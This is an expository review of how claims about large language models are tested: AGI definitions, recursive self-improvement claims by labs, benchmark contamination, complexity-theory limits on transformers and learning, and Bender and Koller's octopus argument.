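# Methods for testing claims about large language models: general intelligence, self-improvement and the stochastic parrot critique

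## The claims in dispute and what would count as a test

Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, learn to predict the next piece of a text. Some executives and researchers hold that LLMs have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to match people across most cognitive work, or will reach it within a few years. Some hold that AI has begun to improve itself. Critics hold that an LLM only recombines text and understands none of it. Researchers have used proofs, experiments, test scores, forecasts and economic models to evaluate these claims, but each method can address only some of them.

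### What a language model is

Training starts with a very large body of text, which software cuts into tokens such as short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. Given a stretch of tokens, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the error for that step (the "loss") is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The training program adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. To write, the system draws a token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

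People already disagree about how much a network must learn to do this well. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks the task forces a model to learn a lot about the world as well as grammar.

A network at this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and on people's ratings of its answers. They also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. This training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with the jump in ability that many users noticed in early 2025, and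 adds that it makes models write longer text. Companies call the text a model writes while working on a problem "reasoning". After such training, the model's probabilities reflect both how people write and what earned a reward. So "it just predicts the next word" correctly describes how the model produces its output, but omits much of what shaped the predictions.

Finally, developers connect the model to tools. When the model writes a command, surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A model in this loop is called an agent. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's employees began copying short snippets of code from chatbots in 2023, that agents began editing whole files in 2025, and that by mid-2026 agents were running code and handing hours of work to other agents.

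A claim about "AI" may concern a bare network, one agent, or thousands of agents working together, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. An unreleased internal model found the proof. GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had just put on sale, only formalised and checked it, so the discovery is weak evidence for claims about Astra.

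### Who claims what

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Within days Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society noted that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Academics had made a version of the claim before Astra. In February 2026 four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), argued in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that the evidence clearly shows it does. They argue that today's systems count as generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", once one makes fair comparisons and drops biases in favour of humans, according to the sentences reproduced in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

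Others think AGI is still a short way off. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects it in two to three years, sooner than in earlier forecasts. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI when the idea was unfashionable, told Musser that Astra does only what Goertzel could do alone, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Those who say AGI is here and those who say it is not are looking at much the same systems, and a good part of their disagreement is about definitions.

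The claim about self-improvement goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote, in a passage Salvaggio quotes, that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first two steps are close to true by definition, but an explosion also requires that each improvement not make the next one too much harder to find. If the difficulty rises fast enough, the gains come more and more slowly.

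Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for the loop, and by 2026 the laboratories were using it to describe their own work. Anthropic uses it to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The company wrote, "We are not there yet", and said that RSI was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Its evidence includes the share of its code written by Claude, which was more than 80% by May 2026. In September, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in *Research acceleration* (2026), set March 2028 as the target for an automated researcher, and admitted that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. Elon Musk had said in March that humans at xAI were "gradually getting less and less in the loop".

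ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) found that some companies count any contribution by AI to the next model as recursive self-improvement (RSI), while others reserve the term for full autonomy. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun pointed out in the article that RSI is years old under the looser definition, because people have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have achieved RSI in the strict sense.

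The sceptics' slogan comes from a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by the linguist Emily Bender with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Most of the paper concerns the risks of ever larger models, including environmental harm and biases hidden in training data too large to inspect. Its best-known thesis is that a language model stitches together word forms it has observed, using probabilities of how they combine, "without any reference to meaning", and that any meaning comes from the reader. The thesis builds on a 2020 thought experiment by Bender and Alexander Koller about an octopus that eavesdrops on an undersea cable. Salvaggio wrote in *🎯🦜* (2026) that the analogy is "increasingly contested", and both Bender and Mitchell published updates on it in 2026. Bender (2026) goes further in *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the term "artificial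 intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. If that is right, the claim "AGI is near" is not well-formed enough to be false.

A fourth position, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed in 2025, is that AI is a "normal technology". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, summarizes the possibility that AI's effects will be profound, yet no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, and slow enough for societies to adapt. Because this view concerns the size and speed of AI's effects, someone can accept every test score of 2026 and still hold it. Anthropic accepts part of the reasoning, in that it expects the remaining bottlenecks to set the pace of change in most people's lives even with full recursive self-improvement. Learning what a drug does over decades of use, for example, would still take decades.

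### Turning a slogan into a test

A claim is testable when it includes a measurable quantity, a threshold, a date or condition, and an observation that a rival view would predict differently. People tend to forget the last requirement, but a prediction that believers and sceptics both make can come true without changing anyone's mind.

"AGI by 2030" fails on all but the date. For Huang it is already true. For Bender it has no definite content. Nothing that happens before 2030 would decide between them. One way to repair it is to measure ability:

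> By 31 December 2030, a single AI system will complete at least 90% of 1,000 computer-based work tasks at least as well as the median worker, as judged by professionals grading blind. The tasks will be drawn at random from all occupations and written after the system's training ended.

Another is to measure effect:

> From 2028 to 2030, output per hour worked in the United States grows by more than 5% a year on average.

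For comparison, the internet boom around 2000 brought growth of roughly 3% a year. If firms need years to reorganise around systems that can already do the work, the ability statement could come true while the effect statement fails, as the normal-technology view would predict. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is close should be willing to bet on both. A strict reading of the parrot thesis predicts that the ability statement fails, because new tasks from every occupation should include many that a system cannot solve by recombining text. It has no clear implication for productivity, which narrow tools could raise on their own. Neither statement captures everything people mean by AGI (the ability statement ignores physical work, for example), and one can dispute the 90% and 5% figures, but critics have to raise these objections before the results are in.

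Few public claims have all four parts. OpenAI's goal of building a research intern comes closer than most. The company announced it in autumn 2025 with a deadline of September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the definition has no threshold for how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. In OpenAI's own records, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so both enthusiasts and sceptics can cite those records. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of LLMs, and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, did set a threshold. They named ten very different tasks in advance and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality.

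### Questions that no score settles alone

Even perfect data would not settle part of the dispute, because people who agree on everything a model does can still disagree about what "understanding" means. Suppose a model correctly answers every question about a story, including questions nobody has asked before. Someone who defines understanding as the ability to use information correctly in new situations will conclude that the model understands the story. Someone who thinks understanding requires experience of the things the words refer to, or an intention to communicate, will conclude that it does not.

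The parrot thesis contains an empirical claim and a conceptual one. The empirical claim is that a model can only recombine patterns from its training text, which predicts that it will fail where those patterns don't apply. The conceptual claim is that manipulating word forms, however well, is not the same as meaning something by them. Improvements in the models bear on the empirical claim but not on the conceptual one, which may explain why the two sides so often talk past each other. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, defend the parrot metaphor on conceptual grounds. They argue that the issue is what kind of process goes on inside an LLM and who bears the burden of it, and that whether the LLM works is irrelevant.

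The reply to Chen and colleagues has the same ambiguity. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus objects that success on benchmarks does not by itself entail general intelligence, and that their argument mistakes ever better approximations of intelligence for intelligence itself. The objection is empirical if it means that an approximation breaks down under unfamiliar conditions, which researchers can test. If it would still apply to a system that never broke down, it is a proposal about how to use the word "intelligence".

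Conceptual claims can still be argued about. One can ask whether a criterion is consistent and whether people would meet it. Sometimes a conceptual claim also suggests something to measure. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet; it would have read far less than a person and learned better. Researchers can measure how much data a system needs to acquire a skill.

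### Benchmarks and contamination

Most of the numbers in this debate come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model an open-source codebase and a real bug report. The model writes a change to the code, and the score is the share of cases in which the change fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. According to Anthropic, scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so high that it can no longer separate good models from better ones. This often happens somewhat below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the answer key.

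A high score shows that the system did well on the tasks tested, under the scoring rule used. Concluding that it "can do software engineering" also requires assuming that those tasks represent the trade, including the parts that can't be checked automatically. Researchers use the term construct validity for how well the score supports that broader conclusion.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, is a more basic problem. Training sets include much of the public web, so they may contain exact copies or close paraphrases of benchmark questions taken from public code or published exams. If a share c of the questions has leaked, and the system recalls every leaked answer and gets a share a of new questions right, its score will be c + (1 − c)a. With a real success rate of 50% on new questions and a leak of 30%, the score is 65%. From the score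 alone, nobody can tell this system from an uncontaminated one that is right 65% of the time.

The remedy is to use questions whose answers cannot have been in the training data. Test-makers keep questions secret, write new ones after training has ended, or draw on unpublished work. Salvaggio describes a study from summer 2026 in which researchers took questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They had AI agents work on the same questions without seeing the papers, then asked the people who wrote the papers to grade the results. The agents could build the experimental setup but did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and abandoning an approach that had plainly failed. This design rules out copying from the papers, but researchers grading rival work on their own question may undervalue an approach they did not take.

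The "Einstein Test", which Hassabis proposed in February 2026, would exclude contamination entirely. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes giving an AI only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and seeing whether it derives, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect. If the AI passed, the result would be very hard to reconcile with the recombination thesis. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the surviving text from before 1901 is tiny compared with a modern training set, and the model might have had too little to learn from.

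Contamination is also an easy excuse for dismissing good results. A sceptic who attributes every good result to leaked answers should, like the enthusiast, state in advance what score on fresh questions would count against their view.

### Three kinds of method

The empirical methods, which all observe real systems, are benchmarks, controlled experiments on behaviour, study of a model's internal workings, measurements of productivity and the scoring of past forecasts. They can establish what a particular system did under particular conditions but not, by themselves, what next year's systems will do. They can also refute a claim that LLMs never do something, because a single good counterexample is enough.

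Claims about the future need modelling, which means writing down how some quantities depend on others and computing what follows. In an example from Genewein and colleagues, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Multiplied together and rounded down, these rates make "effective compute" grow tenfold a year, or ten-billion-fold in a decade. They also cite an estimate of 6 for the efficiency of algorithms, which would double the yearly rate and make the ten-year total about a thousand times larger. Whether capabilities would then rise slowly or explosively depends on a further assumption about how compute turns into ability. Such models can address the claim that self-improvement will accelerate, but only by showing what follows if their inputs hold.

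Formal methods start from definitions and prove theorems. Only a proof can show that something is impossible for every system of a given class, whatever its size and whenever someone builds it. But a theorem applies to a real model only if the model fits the definitions. The assumptions are therefore the first thing to check in any claimed proof that text alone can never yield meaning, or that no feasible amount of computation could produce human-level intelligence from data.

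## Mathematical proofs about what learning machines can do

An argument that uses an impossibility proof to support a claim about AI has three parts. A formal model describes the system mathematically. A theorem shows that no system that fits this description can do a certain task. The bridge is the argument that real systems fit the description and that the task in the theorem is the one people care about. It is often no more than a sentence long. Most disagreements are about the formal model or the bridge, because there is little to dispute in a theorem once mathematicians have checked it.

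The best-known example is from 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that no perceptron can compute "exclusive or", which is yes when exactly one of two inputs is 1. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) goes through the proof. A perceptron, an early neural network with one layer, multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b, and answers yes if the total is positive. Call the two weights w₁ and w₂. When both inputs are 0, the total is b, so b cannot be positive. When only one input is 1, the total is w₁ + b or w₂ + b, and both must be positive. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0. But when both inputs are 1, the total is w₁ + w₂ + b, which cannot be positive if the answer is to be no. Training therefore cannot produce a perceptron that computes "exclusive or", because no weights meet all these conditions.

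The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to networks with a second layer, which can easily compute the exclusive-or function. Anyone who concluded that neural networks in general were a dead end was adding an assumption that the theorem didn't prove.

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar also separate three questions that people often confuse: whether a network can represent a function, whether a finite number of examples is enough to pin the function down, and whether training can find it in reasonable time. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a network with just two hidden units can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. This result concerns the worst case. Some sets of examples are very hard to fit, but engineers seldom encounter them, so they can still train networks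 with billions of weights.

The gap between worst-case difficulty and the difficulty of the problems people meet has already undermined one argument about AI. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argued that settling open mathematical questions will stay hard for computers for the same reason it is hard for people. Their argument rests on a proven theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it follows from the usual axioms. They also assume that this classification accurately measures how hard it is to find proofs in practice. They attributed AI's successes up to then to brute-force search on logically simple statements. One of their examples of a substantial open question was the Navier–Stokes problem, which an OpenAI model settled two years later. The theorem still holds, but the statements mathematicians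 care about seem to be a poor sample of all the statements it covers. Dean and Naibo could correctly reply that there will always be further open questions, but that is a much weaker claim than most readers would take from "inherently difficult".

### Learning human-like behaviour from data

The most ambitious recent proof is the "Ingenia theorem", from the 2024 paper *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* by Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues. They claim to have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". In the proof, an imaginary engineer called Dr Ingenia tries to learn human behaviour from examples under idealised conditions.

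The formal task is called AI-by-Learning. The engineer receives a number K and a way of drawing samples from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s with a behaviour b. The engineer has to produce a program A, with a description no longer than K, that picks human-like behaviours more often than chance. Write B for the set of possible behaviours and B_s for those that count as human-like in situation s. Then the program must satisfy

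> Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program's choice is human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random guess is human-like. The margin ε(n) can shrink as the situations' size n grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. The engineer may also fail most of the time, as long as the chance of success, δ(n), meets the same condition. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours count as human-like, guessing works 1% of the time, and a program that is right 1.1% of the time might pass. Because the requirement is so weak, a proof that it can't be met looks very strong.

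Van Rooij and colleagues prove the task intractable by showing that anyone who could solve it could also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, one can draw samples of n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does better than a coin flip by more than a vanishingly small margin. The problem is to decide which is true. Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so an efficient method for solving it would yield efficient methods for a huge range of problems for which researchers have found none in decades of trying.

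Suppose some method M solves AI-by-Learning efficiently. Give M the samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so chance is 1/2. If a perfect short program exists, M will find a program that beats 1/2 by a noticeable margin, perhaps after several attempts. If none exists, M will fail, because no program it could produce beats 1/2 by that margin. We can tell which case holds by testing M's programs on fresh samples. So M would solve an NP-hard problem efficiently, and almost all complexity theorists believe that no method can do this.

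Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error to an inconsistent definition of D. The criticised paper's informal discussion defines D as the distribution of human behaviour in human situations, but its proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. The reduction needs the broader definition because the strings and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance are unrelated to human behaviour. A method M that learned human behaviour well might fail on those strings, in which case the reduction would not work.

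To show the proof's flaw, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "labels of photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection. Each step still follows, so the proof would show that learning to label ImageNet photographs is intractable, though computers have done this since 2012. It would also show that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones. The theorem establishes only that no efficient learner can learn certain distributions, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

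Guerzhoy doesn't rule out repairing the proof, but sees several obstacles. A repair would need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like", because one can't prove anything about an unspecified distribution. Requiring only that a computer could sample from the distribution is too weak, since that also admits the outputs of cryptographic hash functions, which are designed to look random. One could argue that human behaviour contains unlearnable parts because people can carry out arbitrary algorithms, including hash functions, but people do long calculations on paper, and the problem gets easier if the training data includes that paper. Removing it makes the problem artificial, like asking a machine to predict messages encrypted with a secret key that it never sees.

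The other obstacle is inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns over others before it has seen any data. No method is best on every possible problem, but a method can suit one kind of data very well. Convolutional networks learn efficiently from photographs because their design treats nearby pixels as related. A proof that machines cannot learn human behaviour from data would have to rule out every method whose bias happens to suit that data.

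Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealisations make the engineer's job easier, so the real job can only be harder. Guerzhoy replies that they also made it harder by requiring success on every distribution. That seems right, and language models already meet the standard for written behaviour.

Suppose that only the exact next token counts as human-like. A random guess from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is right once in 100,000 tries, and a language model is right far more often. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly answer that success at one size doesn't refute a theorem about growth with n. But such a theorem also doesn't settle whether training can produce a human-level system of practical size.

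### What a transformer computes in one pass

Other proofs concern what a network can represent, however well it is trained. Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, which pass a text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all token positions in parallel, updating each one with information from other positions. A longer text has more positions but passes through the same number of layers.

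William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that this limits what a transformer can compute before it writes its next token. They modeled a transformer whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Every problem it can solve in one pass belongs to TC0, the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and moderate size. These circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, plus gates that check whether most of their inputs are 1.

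Tracking swaps is an example of what this excludes. Suppose five cups stand in a row, labelled A B C D E, and someone swaps positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 4 and 5. The row becomes BACDE, BECDA, CEBDA and then CEBAD. A person can follow the swaps one at a time, but a network with a fixed number of layers can't do that for an arbitrarily long list of swaps. It can merge neighbouring swaps in parallel, so that 4 swaps take 2 rounds and 1,024 take 10, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list.

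With up to four cups, cleverer shortcuts need only a fixed depth. With five, a 1989 theorem by David Barrington shows that tracking is as hard as any problem in the class NC1, whose circuits may grow deeper as the input gets longer. If NC1 is larger than TC0, as most complexity theorists believe, no transformer of the kind Merrill and Sabharwal describe can track five cups in one pass through lists of every length.

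Writing out the steps removes the obstacle. If the model writes the row after each swap, it can produce the next row from just the latest row and the next swap, so the work per step never grows. Merrill and Sabharwal proved a more general result for a slightly modified transformer in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). If it writes a number of steps proportional to the input's length, it can imitate any machine with a fixed, finite memory, including the cup tracker. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

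The TC0 limit applies to a single pass, but the systems of 2026 write thousands of tokens and run programs before they answer, so it doesn't show, as some sceptics claim, that LLMs can't reason. Even for one pass, the limit may lie far beyond any practical input. If each round of merging took three layers, a 90-layer network could handle about a billion swaps. When a real model loses track after fifty, it's more likely that it didn't learn the method in training.

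Enthusiasts can misuse these theorems too, since a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Lance Fortnow recalls saying in 2022 that machine learning seemed to fail at multiplying large numbers, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. Yet TC0 circuits can multiply, so the one-pass limit doesn't explain the failure. *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention* (2026) gives bounds on multiplication with written-out steps, for an idealised form of attention. Few papers in this area are as plain about the gap between theory and practice as its impact statement, which cautions that the bounds "do not quantify the reasoning requirements of deployed systems".

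### Certifying generality

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) asks whether anyone, including the system itself, could ever establish that a system is generally intelligent. He defines AGI as a relation between an agent and a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as time and memory. The agent must satisfy nine axioms. The breadth axiom requires it to reach a threshold score on all but a share δ of randomly drawn tasks. Other axioms cover learning within a task, combining skills, using tools and knowing how likely it is to succeed.

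One consequence is that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks. Majumdar also calls it a category error to predict when AGI will arrive without specifying them. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the ability statement in the previous section, which specifies the tasks, the graders and the threshold. But the statement doesn't limit the budget, so a system that met the threshold by spending a million dollars on each task would count.

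Some of the other conclusions are stronger than the proofs support. Majumdar writes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the tasks can destroy generality. The proof mixes in a task that the agent fails, and it works only if the share of added tasks exceeds δ. If δ is 5% and the agent fails none of the original tasks, replacing 6% of them with a task it can't do breaks the axiom, but replacing 1% does not. A theorem on robustness is also plainly wrong to conclude that the robustness axiom fails if some disturbance hurts the agent on any share of tasks above zero. The axiom tolerates harm on a limited share of tasks, so with a tolerance of 5% it still holds when 1% are affected.

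The central result uses a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953, which shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Majumdar applies this to the property of being AGI and concludes that no computable procedure can certify it correctly for all agents, including any procedure that an agent might run on itself.

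But Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's agents have limited time. If the number of tasks is also finite, a certifier can run the agent on each task until time runs out, then count the successes. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but the count is still computable. So Majumdar's theorem can hold only where the number of tasks or the running time is unlimited.

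Where the result does hold, it rules out a procedure that is right about every possible agent, but not one that is right about the agents people build or one that sometimes answers "don't know". Similarly, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for all programs, which ones eventually stop, but programmers still prove that particular programs stop.

The theorem applies to outside testers too, but they can still gather evidence by sampling tasks. Majumdar shows that no finite set of observations settles the question for every possible distribution of tasks. Once the distribution is fixed, however, testers can use ordinary statistics. If a system's true success rate were 90%, it would complete 930 or more of 1,000 randomly drawn tasks only about once in a thousand trials. A tester who sees 930 successes therefore has good evidence that the true rate is above 90%. This evidence can be misleading,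 and it applies only to the pool from which the tasks were drawn.

Majumdar also concludes that recursive self-improvement is ill-posed if it relies on a system certifying its own generality. An improvement loop can get by with less. It needs new versions to beat old ones on fresh tasks more often than not, and no step requires a guarantee about all tasks. (Theorems about models trained on their own output raise a separate worry, about loops that receive no information from outside.)

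### When an assumption turns out to be false

Many hardness results have the form "if this conjecture is true, no fast algorithm exists". Several of these conjectures turned out to be false in October 2026.

The most important was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. ETH held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. The strong version, SETH, held that as the number of variables per condition grows, the best possible running time approaches that of trying every choice. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an algorithm, found by an OpenAI model, whose exponent grows like n·log log n/√(log n). This eventually falls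 below cn for any c above zero, so ETH is false, and so is SETH, because it implies ETH. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation. Both refutations have computer-checked proofs.

The algorithm doesn't make anything faster in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. The refutation matters because of all the theorems that assume ETH or SETH.

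A theorem of that kind remains valid as an implication, but it no longer gives a reason to believe its conclusion, which may still be true. One example concerns the amount of computation that attention needs. Attention is the operation by which a transformer's positions gather information. The standard method scores every token against every other, so a million tokens need about a trillion scores. Theorists had argued from SETH that no method could do fundamentally better in general.

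That argument uses the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two lists of N vectors made of 0s and 1s, the task is to decide whether some pair, one from each list, has no 1 in the same place. Checking all pairs takes N² steps, and the orthogonal vectors hypothesis is that no method is much faster. A SAT problem can be converted into this form by splitting its n variables into two halves and listing all 2^(n/2) settings of each half. Each setting becomes a vector with a 1 for every condition it leaves unsatisfied, so two settings whose vectors share no 1 together satisfy every condition. A much faster method for orthogonal vectors would therefore give a faster method for SAT, which would contradict SETH.

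The implication holds in only one direction, so a faster SAT algorithm doesn't give a faster method for orthogonal vectors. Chukhin (2026) reports in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the orthogonal vectors hypothesis is still open. Huang and Chen (2026) show in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* that the hypothesis directly implies that attention takes near-quadratic time, provided the vectors that represent tokens get longer as the text does. There is therefore one less reason to believe in the limit on attention, but it hasn't been disproved.

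For vectors of a fixed length d, Huang and Chen give a faster algorithm. Its running time is close to linear when d is 2 or 3, and grows roughly as n^(4/3) when d is 4 or 5. Transformers often use vectors of length 64, for which the exponent is about 1.94, so the speedup would be small even without the extra factors omitted from the formula. Quadratic running time makes long texts slow to process, but it doesn't limit what a model can understand or learn.

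Theorists are already looking for replacements. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) tries to rebuild some of the lost results on a new hypothesis about SAT problems whose conditions lengthen as the number of variables grows, a case that the guarantee for OpenAI's algorithm doesn't cover. Chukhin proves, without relying on any hypothesis, that circuits of fixed depth need nearly as many gates as exhaustive search to solve orthogonal vectors if the vectors are long enough. These circuits are a weak formal model, with only AND, OR and NOT gates and none of the majority gates of TC0, so the bound doesn't carry over to transformers.

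Of the results in this section, only the limit on attention ever drew support from ETH or SETH:

| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| No perceptron computes exclusive or | Nothing unproved |
| No efficient learner succeeds on every distribution (the Ingenia theorem, read broadly) | NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms |
| One pass of a transformer stays within TC0 | Nothing unproved |
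| One pass cannot track five cups at every length | NC1 is larger than TC0 |
| Written steps extend transformers to polynomial time | Nothing unproved |
| No procedure certifies generality for all agents (Majumdar) | Nothing unproved, but tasks or running times must be unlimited |
| Attention has near-quadratic cost as vectors lengthen (Huang and Chen) | The orthogonal vectors hypothesis |

The remaining assumptions deserve different amounts of trust. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why he believed ETH and two similar conjectures, one about finding three numbers that sum to zero and one about shortest paths. His main reason was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. All three conjectures were disproved within a month, the latter two by algorithms that Anthropic obtained. For P ≠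 NP, the conjecture that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms, Gasarch also had a reason he found more compelling, which is that a fast algorithm for SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Fortnow adds that the new SAT algorithm does not improve on existing algorithms for other hard problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. P versus NP was still open in November 2026. But the October 2026 results are a reason to trust a conjecture less when the case for it is mainly that people have tried and failed to disprove it.

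## Testing whether a model only recombines text it has seen

If a language model only recombines text it has seen, it should do well on familiar problems and badly on equally hard ones that its training text doesn't cover. Most behavioural tests of the stochastic parrot critique measure that gap. The octopus thought experiment behind the critique already contained a version of this prediction.

### The octopus test

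Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to convey (the "communicative intent"). Understanding "Open the window!" then means working out what the speaker wants. They argue that a system that has seen only expressions has nothing to learn this relation from, because the intent concerns something outside language.

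In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are. It replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that in reply to similar messages. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't help, because it would need to map words accurately to things.

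They also gave the last request to GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. One of its five answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. When they had it complete "Three plus five equals", four of the completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and another continued with a story. They wrote that GPT-2 could not do the sum and, they would argue, neither could "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict strings.

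### Did the predictions fail?

The arithmetic prediction failed within the year. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained only to predict text, got almost all two-digit additions right. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) took this result as the starting point for its experiments.

The bear question is harder to score. Current assistants give sensible advice about bears, but they have read bear-safety leaflets, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. The question also has no single right answer, since the usual advice is to fight back against a black bear and play dead with a grizzly. Bender and Koller wrote that the amount of text is irrelevant and that the octopus may listen for as long as it likes, so they can't defend their argument by saying that language models have read more than the octopus. They thought more text wouldn't help because people keep having new things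 to say, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This seems to me the weakest step in the paper's argument, because a system can also answer unlimited questions by learning a procedure, just as a child who has learned to add can add numbers that nobody has added before.

Commentators disagree about whether the octopus story makes a prediction. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, reads it as predicting that complicated questions would necessarily expose the octopus. *To Dissect an Octopus* calls the scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic". *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) says that the octopus test has the same severe drawbacks as Turing's original imitation test and that it sets no specific conditions on the two speakers.

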